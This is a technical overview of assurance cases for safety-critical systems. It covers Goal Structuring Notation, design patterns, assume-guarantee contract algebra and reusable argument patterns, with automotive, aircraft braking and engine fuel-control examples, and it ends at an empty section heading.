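# Design patterns, contracts and Goal Structuring Notation in safety and security arguments

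## What assurance cases, design patterns and contracts are

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for a stated claim about a system. The claim might be that a car's braking controller is acceptably safe on public roads, or that a hospital pump resists tampering over a network. Nobody can test a complex system in every circumstance it will meet, so somebody has to explain why the existing tests and analyses are enough. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes the task as exploring potentially infinite possibilities with finite resources, and accepts that the result can never be an absolute guarantee.

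Engineers rarely design such systems from scratch. They reuse finished components and knowledge of how to solve familiar problems, as Sljivo, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues point out in *Guiding Assurance of Architectural Design Patterns for Critical Applications*. The safety argument can be partly reusable too. One way to achieve this is to combine design patterns (documented solutions to recurring problems), contracts (statements of what a component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers when those needs are met) and argument diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

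### Hazards, safety goals and integrity levels

The car industry takes its safety vocabulary from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). The standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm, as reproduced in *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide by the software vendor Ansys. Engineers look for hazards in the system's behaviour, since that is the part they can change. In a car with an electronic throttle, for example, unintended acceleration is a hazard. An icy road makes that acceleration more dangerous but is not itself a hazard.

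The engineers estimate the risk of each hazard by judging three factors, which the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International lists as exposure (whether people are present), severity (how badly they could be hurt) and controllability (whether a driver or passenger could still avoid the injury). No Magic, a maker of modelling software, gives a severity scale from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) and a controllability scale from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

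This analysis produces a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement. Here, the goal is that the car shall not accelerate unless the driver asks it to. More detailed safety requirements follow from the goal. A functional safety requirement describes what must happen for the car to reach or keep a safe state, and it need not specify a technology. For example, the throttle shall return to idle whenever the accelerator pedal readings are inconsistent. A technical safety requirement then specifies the sensors, the permitted difference between their readings and the time allowed to react.

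The analysis also yields an integrity level, which determines how rigorous development must be. ISO defines four automotive safety integrity levels, from A, the least stringent, to D, the most. Each determines which of the standard's requirements and safety measures apply. Aviation uses the same idea with the letters reversed, so Level A software is the most critical. According to Rushby, DO-178B, the guidelines for aircraft software issued in 1993, required developers to meet 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. A high integrity level therefore places stricter requirements on the development work, though it is easy to misread as a measurement of how safe the finished product is.

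### Safety and cybersecurity

Safety engineering deals with unintended harm. Some of it comes from faults, which can be random hardware failures, such as a sensor wearing out, or systematic failures, such as a programming mistake in every copy of the product. ISO 26262 covers only harm from faults, because its scope is malfunctioning behaviour. Harm can also come from an insufficiency, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. For example, a working camera may still miss a pedestrian against a low sun.

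Cybersecurity deals with harm caused by an adversary, which may be identical to harm caused by an accident. A car that accelerates because of a forged message is as dangerous as one that accelerates because of a broken sensor. Some safety engineers therefore define safety as freedom from losses of any cause, which makes security a part of it. They can point to remedies that serve both, such as a mechanical limiter that keeps a centrifuge below its maximum speed whether the command to speed up came from a faulty sensor or from malware.

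The narrower terms "safety case" and "security case" remain useful because the two kinds of case need different evidence. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a hardware part fails and base a safety argument on that estimate. Attackers choose when and where to attack, so a failure rate observed in ordinary use is little help in predicting an attack. A security case may also cover losses that injure nobody, such as data theft.

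### How safety cases came to need an argument

Safety cases predate the diagrams used to present them. In Britain, the Robens Report of 1972 held that those who create a risk should control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. In 1974 an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the explosion recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Rushby reports that within a decade of their adoption, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, but this figure does not separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes in the same years.

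Many early cases were long narratives about a plant and its design. In the late 1970s, British nuclear engineers were considering an American reactor type that used computers for more of its functions, including the safety-critical shutdown system. They had no good way to fit a computer into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument for how the evidence satisfied the goals. Arguments written in prose were still hard to follow. Researchers who studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument, though it was often convincing once they had done so.

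An assurance case today consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. Holloway writes in *Safety Case Notations* that an argument should convince nobody unless it has adequate evidence, and that evidence is unexplained without an argument. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case, and one about security is called a security case.

Older standards mostly specify only the evidence and leave the argument unstated, which works as long as the technology doesn't change. Aviation's DO-178B let developers substitute an alternative method if they supplied a rationale for it. Rushby explains that this was difficult in practice because the guidelines gave no explicit rationale for their own methods, so developers had nothing to compare the substitute with.

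The argument in an assurance case proceeds by inductive steps, in which the premises strongly support the conclusion without making it certain, so it is rarely a proof. Rushby adds that there is no generally accepted way to measure the strength of this support, so evaluating it depends largely on human judgement.

### Goal Structuring Notation

GSN is a graphical language for writing these arguments. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s through two projects, ASAM ("A Safety Argument Manager") and ASAM-II. *The Goal Structuring Notation*, the university's own account of the work, describes how they first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly to industrial safety cases. The industrial users needed a notation that could present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with methods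 that break software requirements down into a hierarchy of goals. Early trials at companies such as Rolls-Royce were promising but inconsistent, because the notation lacked a settled definition. Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis supplied one, together with a step-by-step method.

A group of companies and academics published the first common standard for Goal Structuring Notation in November 2011. The third version, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), defines six core symbols.

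| Symbol | Shape | What it holds | Example from the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to its supporting goals | "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim | "All identified system hazards" |
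| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left deliberately without support | "All credible hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason why a claim or strategy is acceptable | "Domain Standard 123 permits SIL apportionment approach" |

(SIL stands for safety integrity level, the general industrial counterpart of the automotive levels.)

Two kinds of arrow connect the symbols. A solid-headed arrow runs from a goal or strategy down to whatever supports it, and a hollow-headed arrow runs to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A context or assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the point where it is attached, whereas a justification applies only to the node it is attached to.

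Five nodes, adapted from the standard's main example, are enough to show how a diagram reads:

- **Goal:** all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated.
- **Strategy,** beneath that goal: argue over each identified hazard in turn.
- **Assumption,** beside the strategy: all hazards have been identified.
- **Goal,** beneath the strategy: hazard H2 has a probability of less than one in a million per year.
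- **Solution,** beneath the lower goal: a fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

A complete diagram would have a branch like the last two nodes for every other hazard. The fault tree supports the figure for H2, and the figures for all the hazards together support the top goal. Nothing in the diagram supports the assumption. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, the system could be dangerous even if the top goal were true as worded, because the goal covers only identified hazards. Showing the assumption in its own oval at least helps a reviewer see what to question.

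There is another gap at H2, where the fault tree yields a number but doesn't show why that number is low enough. Holloway writes the same argument in ordinary prose and fills the gap with the justification that one in a million per year is the limit allowed for a catastrophic hazard in that environment. His version also shows that the argument does not depend on the diagram. He proposes five text-based alternatives to GSN for people who think better in words, and admits that nobody seems to have run an adequate experiment on which form works best.

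SCSC expects GSN to help developers, assessors and certifiers understand an argument sooner and dispute the right points, but does not claim that drawing an argument in GSN establishes its truth. Rushby doubts that the notation is precise enough even to provide that help. GSN lets an author connect a goal to its sub-goals without a strategy between them, so two readers may assume different reasons for the step without saying so. He also worries that context nodes are ambiguous. A node labelled "control system definition" beside the claim that the system is safe can mean that the system in operation matches the definition, add a further fact, or merely explain a term. The first reading needs evidence because it is a claim that could be false, whereas explaining a term needs none. Such differences matter more when an argument is reused in another project and readers can no longer ask its author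 what was meant.

### Design patterns

A design pattern documents a solution to a recurring problem. The architect Christopher Alexander proposed the idea for buildings and communities, and software engineers later adopted it. A pattern traditionally has a name, a context (the conditions that must hold for the solution to work), a problem and a solution. For example, a simple safety pattern pairs an actuator, the part that moves something, with an independent monitor. The context is a system that has a safe state, the problem is that a single fault in the control of the actuator could cause harm, and the solution is to let the monitor force the system into the safe state when the actuator doesn't behave as it should. The pattern specifies the roles of the parts and how they interact, but leaves the choice of processor, sensor and code to the designer.

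### Contracts

A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. A pedal sensor might assume a supply voltage within a certain range and guarantee a reading within one per cent of the pedal's true position. If the voltage leaves that range, the guarantee no longer binds the sensor's supplier. One firm can build the sensor while another builds the power supply, and a third party can compare the two contracts before the parts are connected. Contracts may be plain sentences that people review or statements in a formal language that software can check, with precise rules for combining contracts and replacing one with another. A design pattern can also have a contract, which records what any system must provide for the pattern to deliver its benefit.

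### The reuse problem

According to Sljivo and colleagues, the main difficulty with using design patterns in critical systems is that a reused solution was devised outside the system. Some of the evidence can be reused with the pattern, but engineers have to produce the rest for each system. They must show that the pattern suits their problem, that their system meets the pattern's preconditions, and that they have built the pattern correctly.

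Suppose a team takes a throttle monitor with a long, clean record in cars and fits it to a single-engine aircraft. The monitor closes the throttle whenever it detects a disagreement. This is usually safe in a car, because the driver can steer to the side of the road, but losing power just after take-off may cause a crash. The monitor's record in cars, though genuine, therefore doesn't support the claim that it is safe in the aircraft.

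Preconditions can fail in less obvious ways. If the monitor needs its own sensor but the new vehicle has only one, a single broken sensor gives the monitor and the controller the same bad data, and both reach the same wrong answer. Even if the vehicle has both sensors, a programmer may run the monitor on the same processor as the controller, so that one crash stops both. An architecture diagram could show the monitor and controller as two separate boxes whether or not they share a sensor or processor. Somebody has to check whether they do and record the findings in a form that a reviewer can challenge.

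## How assume-guarantee contracts are composed and refined

Engineers can write a contract as a plain sentence, but they can calculate with it only if it has a precise meaning. Programmers were the first to need this precision, and in the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to prove that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds after it finishes. Bertrand Meyer later built the idea into the programming language Eiffel as "design by contract". *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) explains that a routine's caller must meet the entry condition and its supplier must meet the exit condition.

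A brake controller, however, exchanges signals with other parts for as long as the car is running. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) therefore defines contracts over entire histories of behaviour. The work was part of SPEEDS, a European project for industries such as cars and aircraft, where manufacturers bought whole subsystems from suppliers and discovered errors late, when they joined the subsystems together. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) expands the theory to book length.

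### Satisfaction and saturation

In this theory, a behaviour is a complete record of every variable over time, such as the pedal position, supply voltage and sensor reading at each moment of a drive. A component M is the set of all behaviours it allows. Connecting components M1 and M2 gives the intersection M1 ∩ M2, because only behaviours that both allow can happen.

A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that meet the assumptions and G the set that meet the guarantees. Component M satisfies the contract if

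M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, every behaviour of M that meets the assumptions also meets the guarantees. For the pedal sensor introduced earlier, A contains the drives in which the supply voltage stays in range, and G contains the drives in which the reading is accurate to one per cent. The condition places no restriction on the sensor in drives where the voltage goes out of range.

Saturation makes this freedom explicit in the guarantee by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is everything outside A. The same components satisfy the contract as before, because behaviours outside A never counted against them. Saturation is mathematically convenient because two contracts with the same assumptions and the same satisfying components become identical, and the test for satisfaction simplifies to M ⊆ G. The formulas below all assume saturated contracts.

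A saturated contract also makes it obvious that a component is no longer constrained once an assumption fails. The sensor may then report anything, so engineers who care about behaviour under a fault need another contract to cover it. Benveniste and colleagues give an example with a control unit and a monitoring unit. The output should be on only when inputs a and b are both on, and the dangerous event is the output being on while a is off. One contract assumes that the control unit is healthy and guarantees the correct output. Another assumes that the monitoring unit is healthy and guarantees only that the dangerous event never happens.

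Both contracts describe the same system, so the engineers combine them by conjunction, which gives the assumptions A1 ∪ A2 and the guarantees G1 ∩ G2. The combined assumption is that the two units do not fail together. If only the control unit fails, the output may be wrong but is not dangerous.

### Refinement

Refinement settles when one contract can safely replace another. For saturated contracts, C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) if

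A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

For a contract C′ to replace a contract C, it must accept every environment that C accepts, and its guarantees must be at least as strict. Benveniste and colleagues call this relation "dominance" and prove that every component satisfying C′ also satisfies C.

Suppose the original sensor works on 11 to 14 volts and is accurate to one per cent. A sensor that works on 9 to 16 volts and is accurate to half a per cent refines it. A sensor that is ten times as accurate but works only on 12 to 13 volts does not, because the car may supply 11.5 volts. Engineers can use the same relation to check a finished component against a design pattern's contract.

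### Composition

Composing the contracts C1 and C2 of two components gives the contract of the system built from them. Both guarantees hold, so the system's guarantee is G1 ∩ G2. The assumptions are harder to combine because each component is part of the other's environment. If the power supply guarantees the voltage that the pedal sensor needs, the rest of the car no longer has to provide it.

Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, derive the assumption A of the whole from two conditions:

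A ∩ G2 ⊆ A1 and A ∩ G1 ⊆ A2

That is, the outside world together with component 2 must give component 1 what it needs, and the other way round. The system should work in as many surroundings as possible, so they take the largest A that meets both conditions. It consists of the behaviours that lie in both A1 ∪ ¬G2 and A2 ∪ ¬G1. For saturated contracts this simplifies to

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

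The first part contains the behaviours in which both components' assumptions hold. The second contains the behaviours that cannot occur while both components meet their guarantees, so the environment does not have to prevent them.

Two results let suppliers work separately, provided that their original contracts are compatible. First, if M1 satisfies C1 and M2 satisfies C2, then M1 and M2 together satisfy the composed contract. Second, if each supplier replaces its contract with a refinement, the new composition refines the old one.

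### A worked example: message delay

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. One car follows another and receives the lead car's speed and position by radio. A filter discards corrupted messages before they reach the controller, which sets the distance between the cars.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | The car ahead is transmitting and within range | Each message arrives within 60 ms |
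| Filter | Messages arrive from the radio | Each valid message leaves within 30 ms |
| Controller | Messages are at most 100 ms old | The car keeps a safe gap |

In the worst case a message is 60 + 30 = 90 ms old when it reaches the controller, so the radio and filter together discharge the controller's assumption with 10 ms to spare. The composed contract still has an assumption about the outside world, namely that the car ahead is transmitting and within range.

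Now a supplier offers a filter that catches more errors but takes up to 50 ms. Messages may then be 110 ms old, so a premise of the argument for the safe gap is no longer guaranteed. Every component still satisfies its own contract, so tests of the separate parts would all pass. The failed check does not mean that a collision will happen, since most messages may take far less than the maximum time.

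A refinement check would have caught the problem without any analysis of the whole car, because a limit of 50 ms is a weaker guarantee than 30 ms. But the same check would also reject a filter that takes 40 ms, which would be good enough. To find the loosest acceptable contract for a missing part, engineers can use an operation called the quotient. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give its formula, where C is the contract for the whole and C′ the contract for the part that already exists:

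C/C′ = (A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

Here the whole is a link that must deliver messages within 100 ms, and the existing part is its radio. The missing filter may assume that the radio takes at most 60 ms, and must keep the total within 100 ms. If the filter has no information about the radio's actual delay, it must finish within 40 ms. In 2015, Benveniste and colleagues stated that contracts of this kind had no quotient, but Incer and others published a formula for it in 2018. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses the quotient to specify delegated work.

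### The proof rule and the danger of circular reasoning

The reasoning in the example follows a general rule. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write it with triples: ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system which contains M and satisfies A also has property P. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. ⟨A, M1, P⟩: component M1 delivers P if assumption A holds.
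2. ⟨true, M2, A⟩: component M2 delivers A without assuming anything.
3. Therefore ⟨true, M1 ∥ M2, P⟩: the two components together deliver P.

In the example, M1 is the controller, M2 is the radio and filter (plus the transmitting car, to match the rule exactly), A is the 100 ms limit and P is the safe gap. The rule avoids analysing all the parts at once, which is often impossible for large systems. An assumption that is stricter than necessary excludes parts that would have worked. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption, which admits every M2 that would make the system safe.

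The rule is sound because M2 satisfies A unconditionally. Engineers often want each component to rely on the other, but the reasoning can then fail. Suppose each of two cars guarantees to hold its speed as long as the other does. These contracts do not ensure that either car will hold its speed, because if both brake at once, each car's assumption is false and neither has broken its contract. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives the simplest case, in which two systems can do anything and one property is assumed of each in turn. The property follows trivially from itself, although nothing makes either system have it.

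The algebra of contracts avoids the false conclusion. The intersection of the two cars' saturated guarantees contains the behaviours where both cars hold their speed and those where neither does. The composed assumption then requires the outside world to prevent a joint failure, which it cannot do because the cars control their own speed. In Benveniste and colleagues' terms, the two contracts are incompatible.

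Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications*, found a related weakness in reading a contract as "the assumption implies the guarantee". If the implication is judged over a whole history, a component can break its guarantee first and be excused because its assumption fails later. A controller that let the gap close at noon would still satisfy its contract if a message arrived late at one o'clock. They instead require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. Under that rule, each of the two cars must hold its speed at the start, and must hold it for another step if the other has held its speed so far. Neither can be the first to change speed, and they cannot change together, so the circular argument now works.

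The repair works for claims that something bad never happens, because a breach of such a claim occurs at a definite moment. It does not extend to claims that something good eventually happens, since two components could wait for each other forever. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues warn chip designers in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* that circular properties can lead to unsound results even in commercial model checkers, programs that search a design's possible states for errors.

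### Strong and weak contracts

A reusable component may behave differently in each system that contains it. Sljivo therefore separates strong contracts, whose assumptions every system must meet, from weak contracts, which apply only in some settings. A system that violates a strong assumption should not use the component, while one that violates a weak assumption only loses the corresponding guarantee.

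Medawar, Scholle and Šljivo, in *Cooperative Safety Critical CPS Platooning in SafeCOP*, apply the distinction to trucks that follow one another closely and exchange data by radio. A message is late if it misses a deadline of 50 ms, and the truck treats it as missing after 100 ms. The strong contract assumes that the data include the other truck's speed, position and acceleration, and that each truck's maximum braking lies between 5 and 8 m/s². It guarantees that the following truck never commands braking harder than 8 m/s². The weak contracts set the distance between the trucks according to the quality of the data:

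| Late or missing data | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Radio data at most 3 times in a second | Gap of at least 5 m |
| Radio data 3 to 6 times in a second | Gap of at least 10 m |
| Radio data more than 6 times in a second, own sensor data at most 3 times | Cruise control based on the truck's own sensors, gap of at least 20 m |
| Own sensor data more than 3 times in a second while that cruise control is active | Simpler cruise control, gap of at least 30 m |

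Weak contracts complicate the refinement check because their assumptions may contradict one another. No single setting could then meet them all, so a check that included every contract would fail. Sljivo proposes that engineers either discard the weak contracts whose assumptions the current system does not meet, or rewrite each weak contract so that it assumes nothing and guarantees "if A, then G". The rewritten contracts always pass the assumption check, but passing does not show which of them apply. The safety case's author still has to determine this, because evidence attached to a contract that does not apply cannot support the safety case.

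### Deriving safety contracts from fault trees

The algebra applies to contracts that have already been written. In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues use a fault tree to work out what a safety contract should contain. They pick a node that describes a failure of the component, such as "braking command delayed", and turn it into a guarantee that the failure does not occur. They negate the nodes lower in the same branch to get the assumptions. Negation swaps AND and OR, so if either of two delays is enough to cause the failure, the contract has to assume that neither happens. If the failure needs both, the contract only has to assume that at least one of them does not happen.

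Sljivo and colleagues use the example of an aircraft's wheel-braking system, which must issue a braking command within 10 ms of receiving the pedal signals. It has a normal mode, an alternate mode and an emergency brake. The weak contract for the whole system assumes delays of at most 4 ms in the brake control unit, 4 ms in the hydraulics, 0.1 ms on the link between them and 1 ms in the emergency mode. They also had to add the processor platform and the compiler, which affect timing but do not appear in the fault tree. A change to any of these can invalidate the contract.

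The engineers then add a safety kernel, a small and independent mechanism that prevents the worst failures of a larger system. Here it is a watchdog timer, which activates the emergency brake within 1 ms if neither the normal nor the alternate mode has produced a command 9 ms after the pedal signals arrive. Because the kernel is simple, the engineers can verify it formally and give it a strong contract that holds wherever they reuse it. The system's contract now holds if either all the component delays stay within their limits or the timer and emergency brake stay within theirs. The evidence for the component delays can therefore be less stringent.

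The drawback is that much more of the argument now depends on the kernel. The new strong contract for the braking system assumes "sufficient independence" of the kernel and emergency brake from the other modes. A shared processor would undermine that independence, just as it would for the throttle monitor. The kernel's own contract lists no assumptions, although a timer needs power and a working clock. The timing also has no slack, since 9 ms and 1 ms use up the whole allowance.

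### Why contracts are incomplete

Sljivo and colleagues argue that nobody can capture every assumption that a component's safety depends on, so they measure completeness against a particular analysis. A contract is complete with respect to a fault tree if its assumptions cover every node in the branch beneath the guaranteed event. When they added the kernel, the fault tree changed, and the check showed that the old contract was no longer complete. But a fault tree can omit a cause, and a contract derived from it will then omit the same cause.

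The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows the harm such a gap can cause. Its engineers reused software from the previous model that performed a calculation just before lift-off. They left it running during the flight, where it served no purpose, because restarting it would have taken time. A numerical error in the calculation rebooted the processor. Conmy and Bate add in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering* that the engineers did little extra testing of the reused subsystems because they had not changed them, although the relevant assumptions were about the new rocket around the software.

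Timing guarantees are especially hard to reuse in another system because they depend on the processor, the compiler and whatever else is running, and the analyses behind them often use simplified or incompatible assumptions. Sljivo and colleagues expect engineers to repeat the timing analysis for each new system. Engineers can still use the old contract to see which parts of the safety case a change affects.

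Guarantees are also harder to establish for systems that encounter unknown vehicles on the road. Medawar and colleagues call the guarantee of a 5 m gap "inherently incomplete" because it also depends on the weather, the road surface, the accuracy of the data and the physical properties of an unknown truck. New truck models keep entering the market, so no test programme can cover them all. Medawar and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that records every violation and feeds the results back into the safety case.

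The message-delay example has similar gaps. It includes the delay in the radio and the filter but omits any wait before the car ahead transmits, and it assumes that the two cars' clocks agree. A real radio may meet the 60 ms limit only with some probability, which calls for a probabilistic guarantee. An attacker could also send a forged message that is fresh. Some security properties, such as secrecy, are not properties of single behaviours.

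### Informal and machine-checkable contracts

Engineers have to decide how formally to write their contracts. Natural language can express almost any assumption, including where people will use a component or how competent its testers were, but two statements may match only roughly. In an example from Conmy and Bate, one component needs secure communication and another offers a particular security method, so somebody has to judge whether that method is secure enough. Restricted formal languages let software do more of the matching and even generate parts of the argument, but they leave out qualitative information such as the testers' competence.

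The tool OCRA checks contracts written in the formal language Othello. A sample contract in Sljivo's thesis assumes that two inputs are always positive and never differ by more than 0.1, and guarantees that the output is always valid. When engineers divide a component into subcomponents, OCRA checks that the other subcomponents and the permitted environment together meet each subcomponent's assumptions, and that the subcomponents' guarantees together imply the original component's guarantee. AGREE performs a similar check on models written in AADL, a language for describing the architecture of embedded systems.

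Such checks are possible only for some kinds of formula. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), which formalises the algebra in a proof assistant, a program can always decide refinement only if it can always decide whether one set of behaviours lies inside another. Saturation and composition also need the complement of a set, which many modelling languages cannot express. The tool in *Pacti* (2023) works around this by computing a contract that refines the exact quotient, which is safe but may be stricter than necessary. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) apply contract algebra to temporal logic, which can express requirements that something always holds or eventually happens.

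A successful check establishes only that the contracts are compatible with one another. Sljivo requires additional evidence that the components satisfy them. For example, a tool can confirm that 60 ms and 30 ms add up to less than 100 ms, but only measurements can show how long the radio takes in a tunnel full of other transmitting cars.

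## How GSN arguments are turned into patterns and modules

Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Case Patterns* that the same lines of reasoning recur in safety cases, especially within a well-defined field. An argument pattern records such a line of reasoning as a GSN argument with placeholders, which an engineer fills in for a particular system. An argument module is a part of an argument that one team writes separately and another team can connect to its own.

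### The pattern notation

An ordinary GSN diagram has a fixed number of branches, so it cannot express "one branch for each hazard". The pattern extension adds these marks:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Words in curly brackets, such as {software Y} | A placeholder for details of the actual system |
| Triangle beneath a node | Uninstantiated: the node still has a placeholder to fill |
| Hollow diamond beneath a node | Undeveloped: the claim still lacks support |
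| Diamond with a horizontal line | Both uninstantiated and undeveloped |
| Solid ball on an arrow | Multiplicity: repeat the branch as often as the label requires |
| Hollow ball on an arrow | Optionality: include the branch or leave it out |
| Solid diamond on an arrow | Choice: pick, for example, 1 of 3 branches |

Once an engineer replaces {software Y} with "fuel control software", they can erase the triangle, but the hollow diamond stays until somebody supports the claim. SCSC requires authors to clear all these marks from a delivered argument, except that they may deliver a template where the same branch would recur many times. A template is a pattern together with a table of data. The table must settle every option, choice and number of copies, and the template may not contain undeveloped goals.

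A pattern also needs a written description of its purpose, the circumstances in which it applies, the usual mistakes and the work that remains afterwards. An engineer who ignores the circumstances can misapply an argument as easily as they can misapply a design like the throttle monitor, which was safe in cars but not in aircraft.

### Filling in a York pattern

*A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins and Kelly, presents five patterns that link into one argument about a system's software. Kelly's thesis had collected useful but unconnected fragments of argument. Weaver's 2003 catalogue connected its patterns, but it was rigidly structured and concentrated on known failure modes. SCSC now includes the York patterns in an online catalogue, with a warning that some of the material predates the current notation.

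The high-level York pattern reasons from the hazards of a system to the ways in which software could contribute to them. SCSC's standard applies it to an aircraft engine, using this data:

| System | Software | Hazard | Software contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine system | Fuel control software | Fuel starvation | Fuel distribution management |
| | | Fuel starvation | Fuel pump management |
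| | | Fuel starvation | Fuel cut-off valve management |
| | | Fuel exhaustion | Fuel monitoring management |
| | | Fuel exhaustion | Fuel jettison management |

The engineer fills in the pattern from the top:

1. The top goal, "{software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}", becomes a claim about the fuel control software and the engine system. Three context nodes describe the software, the system and the operating conditions.
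2. The next goal is that the software's contribution to the engine system's hazards is acceptable. An assumption beside it is that engineers have correctly identified all the system's hazards.
3. A strategy argues over each hazard in turn. The table has two hazards, so the solid ball on the arrow turns into two goals.
4. A second solid ball produces one goal for each software contribution: three under fuel starvation and two under fuel exhaustion.
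5. Each hazard also gets a completeness goal, which is that engineers have found every way in which the software may contribute to it. The support for this goal belongs in a separate module.

The main argument now has nine goals, and the lowest five still need support. Hawkins and Kelly provide a second pattern for them, which follows the tiers of development from requirements through design to code. At each tier, a choice marked "at least 1 of 2" lets the engineer cite evidence that the software meets a safety requirement, show that the next tier down addresses it, or both. If the engineer relies on the next tier, the pattern repeats there.

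Suppose, for illustration, that the software must never close the fuel cut-off valve in flight without a command from the crew. Without its strategies and context, the finished branch might read:

- **Goal:** the fuel control software is acceptably safe to operate within the engine system.
  - **Goal:** its contribution to the engine system's hazards is acceptable.
    - **Goal:** its contribution to fuel starvation is acceptable.
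      - **Goal:** its management of the cut-off valve is acceptable.
        - **Goal:** the design prevents the valve from closing in flight without a command.
          - **Goal:** the code implements this part of the design correctly.
            - **Solution:** test results and code analysis for the valve function.

Each tier also has two optional goals: that the engineers carried the requirements over correctly from the tier above, and that they dealt with any new hazardous errors. Hawkins and Kelly allow an assumption in place of either goal, but warn that this significantly reduces the assurance the argument provides.

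### A well-formed argument that is wrong

In SCSC's example, one goal in the filled-in diagram still mistakenly refers to "Fuel Control software Y". The data also don't determine whether to include an optional context node, as SCSC points out. Copying and pasting risks leaving placeholders behind, and *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) finds that existing tools mostly leave authors to fill in patterns by hand.

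A more dangerous mistake is to leave a row out of the table, because the finished argument shows no sign of the omission. If the engineer who compiles the table forgets the cut-off valve, fuel starvation has two goals beneath it instead of three. Every placeholder has a value, the number of branches matches the number of rows, and each remaining branch ends in sound evidence. But the software could shut off the fuel to a running engine, and the argument doesn't address this.

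The error makes the completeness goal for fuel starvation false. Hawkins and Kelly call this goal crucial and expect an argument about the quality of the underlying analysis, often a fault tree, to support it. If the engineer only cites the table again, the goal is effectively unsupported.

The table's wording is also a problem, because "fuel pump management" is a function of the software, not a way for it to fail. The software might stop the pump, run it too slowly or start it too late, and the goal does not specify which of these the evidence has to rule out.

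### What a formal account can check

Denney and Pai (2013) gave argument patterns a mathematical definition, which Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns*, develop at length. They define a pattern as

P = ⟨N, l, p, m, c, →⟩

N is the set of nodes, and l gives each node's type, text and status. The function p gives the placeholders and the type of value each accepts. The ranges in m set how many copies of a branch the pattern allows, and those in c set how many alternatives an engineer may choose. The symbol → stands for the arrows between nodes.

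An engineer turns a pattern into an argument by four kinds of step: filling in a placeholder, choosing between alternatives, copying a branch and unrolling a loop. If P ⊑ A means that some series of these steps leads from P to A, the meaning of the pattern is the set of all finished arguments it can produce:

Meaning(P) = {A : P ⊑ A, and A has no placeholders, choices or loops left}

Denney and Pai call ⊑ refinement, but it is a different relation from refinement between contracts. Their definition makes several properties checkable by software:

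- **Structure.** An argument must start from a goal, and a strategy must stand between a goal and its sub-goals. This rules out the unexplained steps that Rushby objected to, although Denney and Pai concede that authors often break the rule in practice.
- **Repetition.** A repeated branch must contain a placeholder that distinguishes the copies. Otherwise "one goal for each hazard" could produce several identical goals.
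- **Loops.** Every loop needs a way out. The York pattern for development tiers has one because the engineer can stop at any tier and cite evidence.
- **Types.** A placeholder for a hazard accepts only a hazard, so software could reject "fuel pump" there.

The order of the steps also matters, because a choice made inside a loop before unrolling it applies to every pass, while unrolling first lets the engineer choose differently on each pass. Denney and Pai left the joining of patterns to later work, and *Composition of Safety Argument Patterns* (2016) addresses this.

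None of these checks would find the missing cut-off valve, because the pattern allows two contributions as well as three. Nor can they determine whether test results are strong enough to support a claim. People have to make such judgements, as one of Denney and Pai's patterns makes explicit. It translates a requirement from ordinary language into a formula that a verification tool can try to prove, and it has optional goals for arguing that the translation is valid. Even if the tool proves the formula, people still have to judge whether it means the same as the original requirement.

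### Modules, public goals and away goals

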